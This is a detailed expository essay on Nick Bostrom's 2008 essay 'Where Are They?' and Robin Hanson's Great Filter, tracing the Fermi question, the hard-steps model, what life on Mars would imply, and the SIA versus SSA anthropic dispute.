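# Nick Bostrom's 2008 essay "Where Are They?" and the Great Filter

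## Fermi's question and Hanson's Great Filter, 1950 to 1998

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars lifeless. If life had begun there independently of life on Earth, he reasoned, then the early steps toward intelligence must be easy, and the obstacle that explains why we see no other civilizations probably comes later, perhaps in humanity's future. That obstacle could be an existential risk, one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

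MIT Technology Review published the essay in 2008, when Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom took the term "Great Filter" from the economist Robin Hanson, whom he credited and who had developed the idea about ten years earlier. Hanson had built on a debate among astronomers and physicists whose name, at least, goes back to a lunch in 1950.

### A lunch at Los Alamos

In 1984 Eric Jones of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote to Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, the three surviving physicists who had been at lunch with Enrico Fermi when he asked his question. Jones collected their replies in *Where Is Everybody?*. On the walk to lunch, the conversation was about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that blamed little green men for the city's missing trash cans. Jones dated the conversation to the summer of 1950 because the magazine ran the cartoon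 on May 20 of that year. At the table, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials.

Fermi's meaning is less certain. York remembered him going through the chances of an earthlike planet, of life on it, of humans given life, and the likely duration of high technology, and concluding that visitors ought to have reached Earth long ago and many times over. York recalled that Fermi then suggested why none had: interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilizations might not last long enough. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, concludes from the letters that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but not the existence of extraterrestrials, and saw nothing paradoxical in their absence. That seems to go beyond the evidence. Gray's extract from York's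 letter begins after the calculation, so it leaves out the contrast between the expected visits and their absence. York also told Jones to discount the "last remarks", apparently the suggestions Gray relies on. All these recollections were written down 34 years after the conversation. The third suggestion, that civilizations do not last, is the one Hanson and Bostrom later worried about.

### Why the crossing time matters

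Fermi published nothing on the subject, and Gray found no use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" in print before 1977. The argument now called that comes more from the astrophysicist Michael Hart. His paper *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He then estimated how long such beings would have needed to get here.

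Hart imagined a civilization that sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, where colonies then send out ships of their own. With no pauses, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waited about as long as the last voyage took before launching again, the time would roughly double. So if nobody has reached Earth only because there hasn't been time, the first spacefaring species took about 10 billion years, the age of the galaxy, to appear, and humanity followed within two million years. Hart thought that too remarkable a coincidence to accept. He also calculated that a fusion rocket would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and slow down again, which he considered modest.

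That left explanations based on the aliens' behavior. Perhaps they prefer contemplation, blow themselves up soon after discovering atomic energy, or keep Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart replied that any such explanation has to hold for every species, at every point in its history after it becomes capable of space travel. One or two civilizations might have died in nuclear wars, but he found it implausible that all of 10,000 had, and he concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the galaxy. His reply also matters for later arguments that disaster explains the empty sky, because they need a disaster that almost no civilization escapes.

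In a 1980 paper that Gray quotes, the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with a self-replicating machine of roughly human intelligence. He estimated that, with present-day rockets, it could explore or colonize the galaxy in under 300 million years. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, described the process again. A probe takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, builds copies of itself from asteroids, and sends the copies on, so the civilization that starts the process pays only for the first probe. He now estimated 100 million years for the whole galaxy, or a few million at a tenth of the speed of light.

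Gray objects that these estimates assume that interstellar travel is feasible, that the galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the colonized worlds, and that the colonies would persist for millions or billions of years. The objection is fair against Hart, whose "therefore they do not exist" does not follow logically because any of these assumptions could be false. Such certainty also affected research funding. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he ended NASA's funding for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

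The objection has less force against a probabilistic version of the argument, which is all that Hanson and Bostrom needed. This version starts with a prior, the probability one gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability one gives it afterwards. The evidence here is the observation of no visitors, no signals and no visible engineering in space, which Brin (1983) named the Great Silence in a paper of that title. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that observation and a high prior for many civilizations having arisen, a definition close to the one in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018).

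How much weight the silence deserves depends on how visible other civilizations would be. Gray notes that radio searches have covered only a small part of the spectrum, and Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, remark that most people who work on SETI do not find its lack of success puzzling. The absence of colonists and of rebuilt stars is stronger evidence, and Hanson relies mainly on it.

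### Hanson's nine stages

Hart had asked whether anyone else was out there. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked what the emptiness implies for humanity's future. He wrote the first version of the essay in 1996 and last revised it in 1998. It contains a list, admittedly incomplete, of the stages between a lifeless star system and a civilization that spreads across the universe:

1. The right star system, including organic molecules
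2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells, such as bacteria
4. More complex single cells
5. Reproduction by sex
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Large-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A "colonization explosion"

Hanson argued that the last stage requires little, although it may look the most fanciful. Even if most of humanity's descendants were content to stay at home, a few would try to expand, as long as their society was competitive enough for some members to act on other views. Those few would come to outnumber the rest. He put the chance of this happening within a million years at better than one in a thousand. The results would be hard to miss, since colonists would take asteroids apart for materials and surround stars with solar collectors. Yet astronomers can explain what they see in this galaxy and others by physical processes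 with no purpose behind them.

So at least one transition on the list must be far less likely than it looks. That step, or set of steps, is the Great Filter, and the chance of getting through it must be tiny. Hart's conclusion concerned only our galaxy, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), which restates his case, adds that civilizations could still be common elsewhere in the universe. But Hanson's argument covers other galaxies too, because an expansion at near light speed would cross the gaps between them. The filter therefore has to explain why no expansion has reached us from any of the roughly 10²² stars close enough for one to have arrived by now.

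The essay's central trade-off is between *p*, the chance that a star system reaches stage 8, and *q*, the chance that a civilization at stage 8 goes on to stage 9. Since no expanding civilization has reached us from any of 10²² stars, 10²² × *p* × *q* cannot be much more than 1. If *p* is 10⁻²², then *q* can be close to 1 and the filter is behind us. If *p* is as high as 10⁻¹⁰, *q* can be no more than about 10⁻¹², and nearly every civilization like ours fails to expand. Evidence that life and intelligence arise easily is therefore evidence that we are less likely to expand. Hanson concluded that if humanity cannot find the improbable steps in its past, it should take nuclear war and ecological collapse more seriously than it otherwise would.

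Humanity could survive even if *q* is small. Hanson allowed that travel between the stars might be effectively impossible even for machines, in which case humanity would have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system. He also considered that astronomers might have misunderstood what they see, and that the apparently dead stars are full of life. He thought both possibilities were less plausible than a series of very unlikely steps in biology.

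### Five locks in one hour

An obvious difficulty with putting the filter in biology is that life on Earth appeared fairly early and got through all of those steps, which seems to suggest that they were not so hard.

The physicist Brandon Carter had worked out most of the answer in 1983. As Mills and colleagues explain it, Carter noticed that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's 10-billion-year life. If intelligence typically took much less time than that to evolve, humans should have appeared when Earth was younger. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, the timescales of two unrelated processes would match by coincidence. Carter preferred the third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it never appears on nearly all planets. Where it does appear, it must do so before the star dies, and the inhabitants see only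 their own success. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produced observers can be observed from within. Carter's model contains one or more hard steps, which are evolutionary steps whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable.

Hanson illustrated the model with a burglar's problem. You have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long as the one before. You will succeed about once in ten thousand attempts. Hanson calculated what the successful attempts look like.

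| Lock | Expected time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

An average of 0.24 hours is left over. The easy locks take about their usual time, but the fourth and fifth take equally long, even though one is ten times harder than the other.

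This happens because the hour is so short compared with the expected wait that a hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in it. A harder lock makes that likelihood smaller, so fewer people succeed. Among those who do succeed, every way of dividing the available time among the hard locks is about equally likely, however hard each lock is. Replacing the five-dial lock with a ten-dial one would make success vastly rarer but leave the average time at about 0.24 hours.

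So a quick step in the history of life may still have been very improbable. Life's appearance within the first half billion years or so after Earth cooled does not show that life starts easily. The model predicts that hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through time. Hanson thought the fossil record fitted this, and after allowing for environmental changes such as the slow build-up of oxygen, he estimated roughly seven to nine hard steps, typically 0.3 billion years apart. The model also implies that about 0.3 billion years should remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable. The models that Mills and colleagues cite give 1.0 to 1.9 billion, which suggests fewer steps than Hanson's estimate, but a single interval is weak evidence when the intervals vary so widely.

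Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. Carter had assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the life cycle of the star. But if complex life had to wait billions of years for the planet's surface to become suitable, humans may have appeared roughly when conditions first allowed it, and their late arrival would not require extraordinary luck. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, *p* is higher and the filter must lie elsewhere.

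### Eleven factors of a hundred

To about nine biological steps Hanson added two of a different kind, which a planet either passes within a short time or fails for good. One is getting the right sort of planet around the right sort of star. The other is humanity "either succeeding or destroying itself soon". If each of the eleven cuts the odds by a factor of 100, the total is 100¹¹, or 10²², which is the filter he needed. For the two one-off steps a factor of 100 means a 1 percent chance of passing. For the others it means an expected wait of about 30 billion years, a hundred times the typical 0.3 billion. (This conversion is rough, since the steps share one long window and do not each have a slot of their own.)

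The filter need not be spread so evenly, as Hanson said. A single step could account for nearly all of it. But his even split, which puts most of the filter in the past, still leaves humanity with only a 1 percent chance of getting through the last step.

Hanson had already applied the argument to Mars. In August 1996, a month before the date on his first version, David McKay and colleagues reported possible traces of ancient life in a Martian meteorite, a claim that other scientists disputed. Hanson argued that the implications depended on where the life came from. If it had originated independently, the path from dead matter to single cells must be fairly easy, unless early Earth and Mars shared some unusual environment, and hope for our future would depend on other past steps having been hard. If life had traveled from one planet to the other, we would know little more than before. He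 applied the same reasoning to radio signals from another civilization, which would be bad news, and worse the closer their source was.

Even if simple life arises often, a filter could still be behind us, at a later step such as the development of intelligence. Tipler told The Independent in January 1997 that he believed this step to be "fantastically improbable".

Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he considered least understood. He doubted astronomers' suggestion that advanced civilizations all learn to give up expansion, because nothing in social science suggests that they would do so reliably enough. He allowed that nuclear war or ecological disaster might conceivably stop all but one in a million worlds at our stage, but he thought this unlikely, and it would still leave sixteen of the twenty-two powers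 of ten unexplained. He thanked Carter, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (listed as "Niklas"), among others, for comments. Sandberg later co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, and Bostrom published his own version of Hanson's argument a decade later.

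## The argument of the essay, 2007 and 2008

The argument began as a radio talk that BBC Radio 3 commissioned for *The Essay*. SFFaudio's *BBC Radio 3 talks about Life, But Not As We Know It* (2007) lists it as the last of three talks on alien life that the station broadcast that July. Bostrom (2007), in *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope*, already hoped for a sterile Mars and asked whether the Great Filter was behind us or ahead of us. Discovering aliens would be evidence of a danger that exists whether or not anyone looks, and would do no harm in itself. The description that SFFaudio quoted misses this distinction, saying he believed that the discovery would be a disaster and lead to the end of civilization.

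MIT Technology Review published a longer version of Bostrom's argument online on April 22, 2008, and printed it in the May/June issue. The philosophy journal Collapse also published the essay in its fifth volume. The Future of Humanity Institute was then about three years old and had a handful of researchers. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, one reason the institute studied aliens was that their presence or absence bears on humanity's chances of avoiding existential risk.

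The longer version credited Hanson, whom the radio talk had not mentioned. It added estimates of how fast a civilization could settle the galaxy, a fuller argument against the idea that aliens stay at home, and a condition that a future disaster must meet to count as a filter. In the talk, Bostrom had said that humanity might eventually recover from nuclear war, environmental disaster or a deadly superbug. In the essay he listed all three as possible existential risks, but specified a nuclear war fought with far larger arsenals than today's.

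### The argument in seven steps

The essay is informal, but its argument can go into numbered steps:

1. Nobody has seen any sign of a civilization beyond Earth.
2. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, the observable universe has about 100 billion galaxies, and many planetary systems are much older than ours.
3. So at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization we could see must be extremely improbable.
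4. The improbable step, or most of it if there are several, is either behind us or ahead of us.
5. If it is ahead, nearly all civilizations at our stage fail before they spread through space, and we have no reason to expect better luck.
6. If life began independently on Mars, the earliest steps are probably easy, which makes a filter ahead more likely.
7. So we should hope that Mars has always been sterile.

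Bostrom wrote that the filter follows from the two facts at the start. That inference holds only if some other civilizations would have become visible to us had they existed, an assumption he defended separately.

### Why they would not all stay at home

He thought the most likely colonists were von Neumann probes, self-replicating spacecraft like Tipler's with artificial intelligence in control. In the radio talk, Bostrom imagined each probe making ten copies, which would put billions of them in flight within a few centuries. (Nine rounds of copying are enough for the first billion.)

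The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. Bostrom estimated that the probes could reach every planet in it within about 2 million years at a tenth of the speed of light, including time for building copies. At a hundredth, they might need 20 million years. Both figures are short compared with the billions of years that intelligence took to evolve on Earth, so the argument does not depend on fast probes.

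Bostrom gave five reasons to doubt that the silence is due to civilizations that could colonize the galaxy but prefer not to. Life on Earth has spread into every place that can support it, even radioactive waste dumps. Humans have settled all over the planet and maintain a space station at great expense. Most minerals and energy are in space, so a civilization with cheap spaceflight has a motive to go there, whether it wants a larger population, supercomputers or giant temples. A civilization that stays at home could change its mind after 50,000 years, a delay too short to matter. If one civilization stays at home forever, another can fill the galaxy instead.

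Like Hart's argument, the essay's depends mostly on the possibility that at least one civilization would launch probes even if the others didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the galaxy has produced a thousand civilizations and that each had only a 1 percent chance of ever launching probes. The chance that none of them did is about 1 in 23,000. But this calculation is valid only if their decisions are independent. If they all stay at home for the same reason, for example because travel between stars doesn't work, a thousand civilizations are no more likely to produce an exception than one.

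Bostrom could not rule out that advanced civilizations are hiding from us, perhaps watching Earth as people watch animals in a zoo. He found this less plausible and set it aside. Readers who do not set it aside have a third possibility to consider, besides a filter behind us and a filter ahead of us.

### Which past steps could be the filter

Carl Sagan wrote in 1995 that the origin of life must be highly probable, since life appears as soon as conditions permit. Bostrom replied that hardly any evidence supports this, and that biologists cannot yet calculate how probable any step toward intelligence was. He suggested two signs that a step was very improbable.

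One sign that an evolutionary step could be the Great Filter is that it happened only once. Flight, sight, photosynthesis and limbs all evolved several times, so none of them can be the filter. The other sign is that the step took a very long time to happen even after its prerequisites were in place. A long delay could mean that several mutations had to occur together, each harmful on its own.

The origin of life seems to show both signs of an improbable step. As far as anyone knows, it happened only once, and several hundred million years separate the formation of Earth from the first known life. Bostrom noted that laboratory attempts to recreate it had produced little more than a few simple amino acids. His other leading candidate was the change from prokaryotes, the simplest cells, to eukaryotes, which keep their genes in a nucleus. That change took about 1.8 billion years and also seems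 to have happened only once. He considered sexual reproduction and multicellular life strong candidates too, but thought the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans was a weak one because it was quick.

Neither sign is very reliable. A step can look unique because its first success prevented a second. For example, early cells may have eaten the chemicals from which other life could have started. A step can also take a long time because the conditions for it don't yet exist. Hanson had pointed out that large complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time when oxygen came to dominate the atmosphere, after iron in the oceans had finished absorbing it. Eukaryotes need oxygen, so they could hardly have been widespread earlier. If the step required oxygen, life spent much of the 1.8 billion years waiting for the planet to change, and the delay is little evidence of how much luck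 the step needed. Even when a delay does indicate a hard step, in Carter's model we can't infer from it how hard the step was.

This shows that a filter behind us is possible, which was Bostrom's immediate purpose, but it does not show that there is one.

### "It happened here, so it must be common"

Bostrom argued that the existence of intelligent life on Earth gives us no reason to think that it is common elsewhere. He compared the hypothesis that intelligent life arises on a significant fraction of suitable planets with the hypothesis that it arises on one in a million billion. Under both, any observers will find themselves on a planet where intelligent life arose, so our finding ourselves on one does not favor the first hypothesis. Carter had already identified this observation selection effect. Bostrom used it to answer the many people who find it hard to believe that the one planet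 we have studied closely is also the only one in the galaxy with intelligent life.

The reply works only if the universe is large enough that intelligence probably arises somewhere. It also requires that our existence not count as evidence for either a crowded universe or a nearly empty one. This conflicts with the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses with more observers like oneself.

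The example also shows how large the filter has to be. If every star had one suitable planet, odds of one in a million billion per planet would make a second civilization in our galaxy very unlikely, but there would still be about 10 million in the observable universe. That could explain why nobody in our galaxy has reached us, but not why nobody has arrived from another galaxy, which was the larger puzzle Hanson had posed.

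### What a filter ahead would have to do

Bostrom argued that a disaster counts as the Great Filter only if it stops virtually every advanced civilization. A disaster could therefore be likely to destroy humanity and still be a poor explanation for why we see no sign of other civilizations.

A Great Filter in our future cannot be a collapse from which a civilization can recover. The Roman Empire and the Maya civilization fell, but a delay of a thousand years is trivial when some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Civilizations there could have failed a thousand times and still reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also poor candidates, because they strike at random and some civilizations would escape them. Sandberg and colleagues later argued that even if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, this would do little to resolve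 the paradox, because a hundred out of every 10,000 would remain.

Bostrom thought the best candidate for a Great Filter in our future was some technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always leads to existential disaster. He didn't identify one. His list of existential risks included engineered diseases, weapons based on nanotechnology, superintelligent AI with destructive goals and high-energy physics experiments, and he expected others that nobody had thought of yet. He claimed only that it was not far-fetched to suppose that some technology meets both conditions.

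*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) proposes biotechnology as a way such civilizations could end. In one of its examples, a million people are each able to end their civilization, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any given year. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000 per year. At that rate, half of all civilizations would stop communicating within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would still be communicating after 56,000 years.

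The final number is small enough for a Great Filter, but the calculation leaves out expansion into space. At the same yearly risk, more than a third of civilizations would survive for a thousand years. Bostrom thought humans might build self-replicating probes within decades, centuries or millennia, which means many of the surviving civilizations could have launched some. A technology that stops virtually every civilization therefore has to arrive before interstellar probes and act quickly.

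If such a technology exists, a warning may not save us. Hanson hoped that knowing about a filter ahead would at least improve our chances. But other civilizations could have looked at an empty sky and drawn the same conclusion, and nearly all of them would have failed anyway. We could expect to do better only if we had some advantage they lacked, and Bostrom saw no reason to think we have one.

### Surviving without expanding

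Bostrom defined a filter ahead of us as something that prevents almost all civilizations at our stage from colonizing space on a large scale and becoming visible to others. But when he explained what this would mean for humanity, he supposed that almost all intelligent species go extinct before they master space colonization, and concluded that we should expect to go extinct too. The conclusion follows from that supposition, but the fact that a species could survive without expanding into space means that the supposition doesn't follow from his definition.

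Hanson had seen this and named impossible star travel as one way it could happen. When he gave humanity a 1 percent chance of passing the final step, he counted both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization as failures. Verendel and Häggström (2015) are similarly careful in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*. They define *q* as the chance of becoming a civilization visible across the observable universe, and describe a low *q* as bad news for our prospects of colonizing it.

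The definition of existential risk partly closes the gap, because it includes permanent and drastic losses of potential as well as extinction. In his own version of the essay, Bostrom listed a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, which could keep humanity on Earth without killing anyone. The magazine text that Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future?* quotes at length omits this item and lists only ways humanity could be destroyed.

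If nobody can travel between stars, humanity never had a future among them to lose, and people might still live well on Earth for a very long time. This would not be a catastrophe, though it would have disappointed Bostrom, who hoped that humanity would use its "thousands of millennia" to develop into something posthuman and far greater than it is now.

Bostrom answered that we should be extremely reluctant to call any technology impossible forever unless it conflicts with a physical law. Space travel itself had been science fiction only fifty years earlier. This is a good reason to give the possibility a low probability but not to ignore it, especially since finding life on Mars would raise its probability along with that of extinction.

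### Mars in numbers

Bostrom described the effect of discovering life on Mars qualitatively. If life had started twice in one solar system, he reasoned, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, so the filter would be less likely to lie at the beginning and more likely to lie ahead. In a later conversation quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), he again spoke of a shift in probabilities rather than proof.

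The size of the shift depends on what one believed beforehand, as the invented numbers below illustrate. They already account for the silence. In this example, the whole filter sits in one of three places: before simple life, between simple life and us, or ahead of us. If it comes before simple life, Mars had no chance of producing its own; otherwise, Mars had a 50 percent chance.

| | Before simple life | Between simple life and us | Ahead of us |
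|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal priors** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After finding independent microbes | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| After finding Mars sterile | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **Priors that favor a hard origin of life** | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| After finding independent microbes | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| After finding Mars sterile | 82% | 15% | 3% |

Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would eliminate the first column and leave the ratio between the other two unchanged. With equal priors, the probability that the filter is ahead rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With priors of 70, 25 and 5 percent, it more than triples, from 5 percent to 5/30, or about 17 percent, but a filter behind us is still five times as likely as one ahead. Someone who already thinks complex cells were an extraordinary accident can therefore learn of such life on Mars and stay fairly calm.

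The table also counts every filter ahead as equally bad. Suppose a quarter of the probability assigned to "ahead" is for the case where star travel is impractical and civilizations survive at home. With equal priors, the probability of a disaster ahead then rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and the rest of the increase in "ahead" goes to a future in which humanity survives.

Finding Mars sterile would be weaker evidence about the filter's location than finding life there. Suppose the filter is equally likely to lie before simple life, between simple life and us, or ahead of us. If it lies before simple life, Mars is certain to be sterile; otherwise, Mars has a 50 percent chance of being sterile. Finding it sterile then lowers the probability that the filter is ahead of us from 1/3 to 1/4. If Mars was so inhospitable that it had only a 10 percent chance of life even if life starts easily, the probability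 falls only to 32 percent. Whether Mars is sterile or not, the inference concerns only life that began independently of life on Earth.

Complex fossils would be worse news because they would also rule out later steps as the filter. A multicellular organism would show that evolution had produced complex cells twice, and a vertebrate would leave only the steps between vertebrates and us as candidates for a filter in our past. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) states the general rule that life elsewhere is worse news the closer its development is to ours.

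Bostrom thought that vertebrate fossils would make it very probable that most of the filter is ahead. If the weight in the middle column is split equally between steps before and after the first vertebrates, the fossils would raise "ahead" to 67 percent with equal priors, but only to 29 percent with the priors that favor a hard origin of life. His stronger conclusion holds only if the path from vertebrates to human intelligence is fairly easy. That path took hundreds of millions of years and, as biologists whom Hanson cites had stressed, substantial tool use like ours evolved only once. By Bostrom's own two signs, the whole path is therefore a reasonable candidate for the filter, although he had called its last part, from *Homo erectus* onward, a weak one.

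### Filters on both sides

Bostrom conceded that the whole filter need not be in one place. Intelligent life might be extremely unlikely to arise and also very unlikely to survive long enough to colonize space. A barren Mars would therefore give "some grounds for hope" but no guarantee.

That hope is limited. If the chance of a star system producing a civilization like ours is 10⁻²², the sky will probably look empty whether such civilizations nearly always expand or do so only 1 percent of the time. So if a step in our past was hard enough, the silence would no longer be a reason to expect disaster, but every other reason, such as the size of nuclear arsenals, would be as strong as before.

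Bostrom still wanted space agencies to explore Mars. We would at least learn something about the risks we face from bad news, and not looking would not protect anyone. A search also would not make us more pessimistic on average. With equal priors and the assumptions in the table, there is a 1/3 chance of finding microbes, which would raise the probability of "ahead" to 50 percent, and a 2/3 chance of finding Mars sterile, which would lower it to 25 percent. The weighted average is 33 percent, the same as before the search.

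He suggested that the greatest benefit of SETI might be to make people think about such questions, which academics tended to avoid because they did not want to look like cranks. He observed that large telescopes and NASA satellites made the subject more respectable.

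## Reception in 2008 and the objections that followed

Magazines and blogs discussed the essay within a few months, and most accepted its reasoning. Reason magazine recommended it as a choice between two explanations of the silence, that intelligence hardly ever evolves or that it nearly always destroys itself. The Wilson Quarterly's *Earth Exceptionalism* (2008) connected the essay to the Phoenix spacecraft, which had landed in the Martian arctic on May 25. Bostrom was hoping for "dead rocks, lifeless sands".

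The Wilson Quarterly's short summary overstated the starkness of Bostrom's argument. It left out the condition that life on Mars must have begun independently of life on Earth. It also described a filter ahead of us as the destruction of all other civilizations, which ignores those that survive but never expand.

Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) appeared a week after the essay went online. It disagreed only with Bostrom's hope for a posthuman future, arguing that nothing in history suggests human nature can change. This objection affects how much humanity stands to gain by surviving, but not where the filter is.

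Readers of the post were more critical. One called the argument circular because it places a filter behind us if life is rare and ahead of us if life is common, and so implies a filter whatever anyone finds. But Bostrom inferred the filter from the lack of any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, and he used the possible discovery of life only to judge where the filter lies. The same reader preferred to think that advanced life is intrinsically rare, which in Hanson's and Bostrom's terms is a filter behind us.

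This reader also thought that common complex life would be good news, because it would show that the galaxy has been hospitable for a very long time, just as a rainforest shows that its surroundings have been. Abundant complex life would indeed be evidence against frequent natural disasters that sterilize planets. But it would also make the galaxy's silence harder to explain, so whatever keeps such life from spreading would have to be stronger.

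Another reader calculated that if the galaxy contained 1,000 civilizations, the nearest would be about 3,000 light-years away, and there would be 200 million stars to search for each civilization. This helps explain why radio searches have found nothing, but not why nobody has come, since a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover that distance in 30,000 years. As someone else replied, one civilization could easily have a head start of millions or even billions of years.

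Researchers still cite the essay when discussing what finding alien life would mean for humanity. For example, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites it for the point that finding simple life that arose independently would have different implications from finding complex or technological life.

### Is our own existence evidence?

A more serious challenge came in March 2010, when Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* that the filter is probably ahead of us. Her argument needs no evidence from Mars. It relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favors hypotheses under which more observers like oneself exist.

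Her diagram shows three possible worlds with three planets each. In every world, only one planet gets through the filter.

- In the first world, the filter comes before life. Only one planet has life, and intelligence evolves there.
- In the second, it comes before intelligence. All three planets have life, but only one has intelligence.
- In the third, it comes before space colonization. All three planets have intelligence, but only one civilization colonizes space.

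We know that intelligence appeared on our planet recently. One planet in the first world fits that description, one in the second and three in the third, so we could be on any of five planets. If the three worlds were equally likely to begin with, SIA makes us equally likely to be on each of the five. The probability that we live in the third world, with the filter ahead of us, therefore rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

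The effect is much larger with more planets. If each world has 1,000 planets and one gets through the filter, the third world contains 1,000 of the 1,002 places, and the probability of a filter ahead is 99.8 percent. Evidence from Mars would then barely change that probability. If Mars had, as before, a 50 percent chance of producing its own life unless the filter comes before simple life, finding microbes would raise the probability to 99.9 percent, and finding Mars sterile would lower it to 99.7 percent. With a million planets, even someone who initially gave the third world a probability of 0.1 percent would end up at 99.9 percent.

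The self-indication assumption (SIA) contradicts Bostrom's claim that our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Under SIA, we have reason to think intelligence evolves easily, because there would be more observers if it did.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) illustrate the conflict with a coin toss in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on whether evolution shows that human-level AI is feasible. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them and have not yet seen your number. Under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it puts 100 times as many people in your position.

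Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Heads and tails are then still equally likely at this point, since everyone in the group is in your position either way. Shulman and Bostrom present SSA as a formal version of the reasoning Bostrom used in the essay.

Both rules have awkward consequences. If you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, SSA makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, although the coin was fair. SIA returns the odds to even, but it can override almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even if all other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis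 is false. Shulman and Bostrom consider the choice between the two rules unsettled.

The choice affects the result more than any other assumption in *Where is everybody?* (2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude carried out for Ethan Mollick. It puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 73 percent if we draw no conclusion from our own existence, and at 54 percent if we reason as if we were picked at random from everyone in every civilization.

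### Attempts to escape Grace's conclusion

One response is that we know far more about ourselves than that we are a young civilization. We know Earth's history, its creatures and its distance from the Sun, and nobody on another planet could be having our exact experiences. It is therefore unclear why the number of other civilizations should matter.

*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises this objection and then withdraws it because of a simple example. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth. If the filter is early, only one of them has life; if it is late, all four do. The chance that life exists on Earth is 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one, so our being here favors a late filter by four to one. The argument no longer relies on counting other civilizations. The remaining disagreement is about whether to treat our presence on Earth as something that might not have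 happened, as the example does, or as the starting point for all our reasoning, as Bostrom did.

*SIA won't doom you*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Grace's result depends on which worlds one considers. It describes two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one, all initially equally likely. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations like ours as the other. SIA makes the more crowded world in each pair more likely, but the probability of a late filter stays at 1/2. Grace answered in the comments that the argument works only if the worlds with early filters are larger, and that among worlds of any given size SIA makes a late filter more likely. Her answer seems right, since there is no reason to expect a universe to contain more planets because its filter comes early.

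According to the same reply, the silence means little in a very young galaxy and a great deal in a very old one, so we should count only civilizations that arose at about the same time as ours. Grace agreed that civilizations at other times are not in our position, but she thought this made no difference as long as the filter had worked the same way throughout.

Grace's argument persuaded Hanson, at least at first. He already accepted SIA, partly because it blocks the usual doomsday argument, which holds that our place in the sequence of human births means the sequence will probably end soon. In *Very Bad News*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that Grace's argument had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and made him far more eager to improve humanity's refuges.

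By November he sounded less certain. In *Beware Future Filters*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he reported that Grace's undergraduate thesis had found the same tendency under all three main ways of reasoning about one's place in the universe. He also calculated that even if only a tenth of the filter is ahead of us, our chance of expanding is at most 1 percent. More than 10²⁰ old stars are in view with no visible civilization around any of them, so the filter must reduce the odds of one arising by at least twenty powers of ten, and a tenth of that is two powers of ten.

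He still thought almost all of the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, because none of the future disasters he could list seemed nearly powerful enough. This is hard to reconcile with a strict use of SIA, which would outweigh that sort of judgment.

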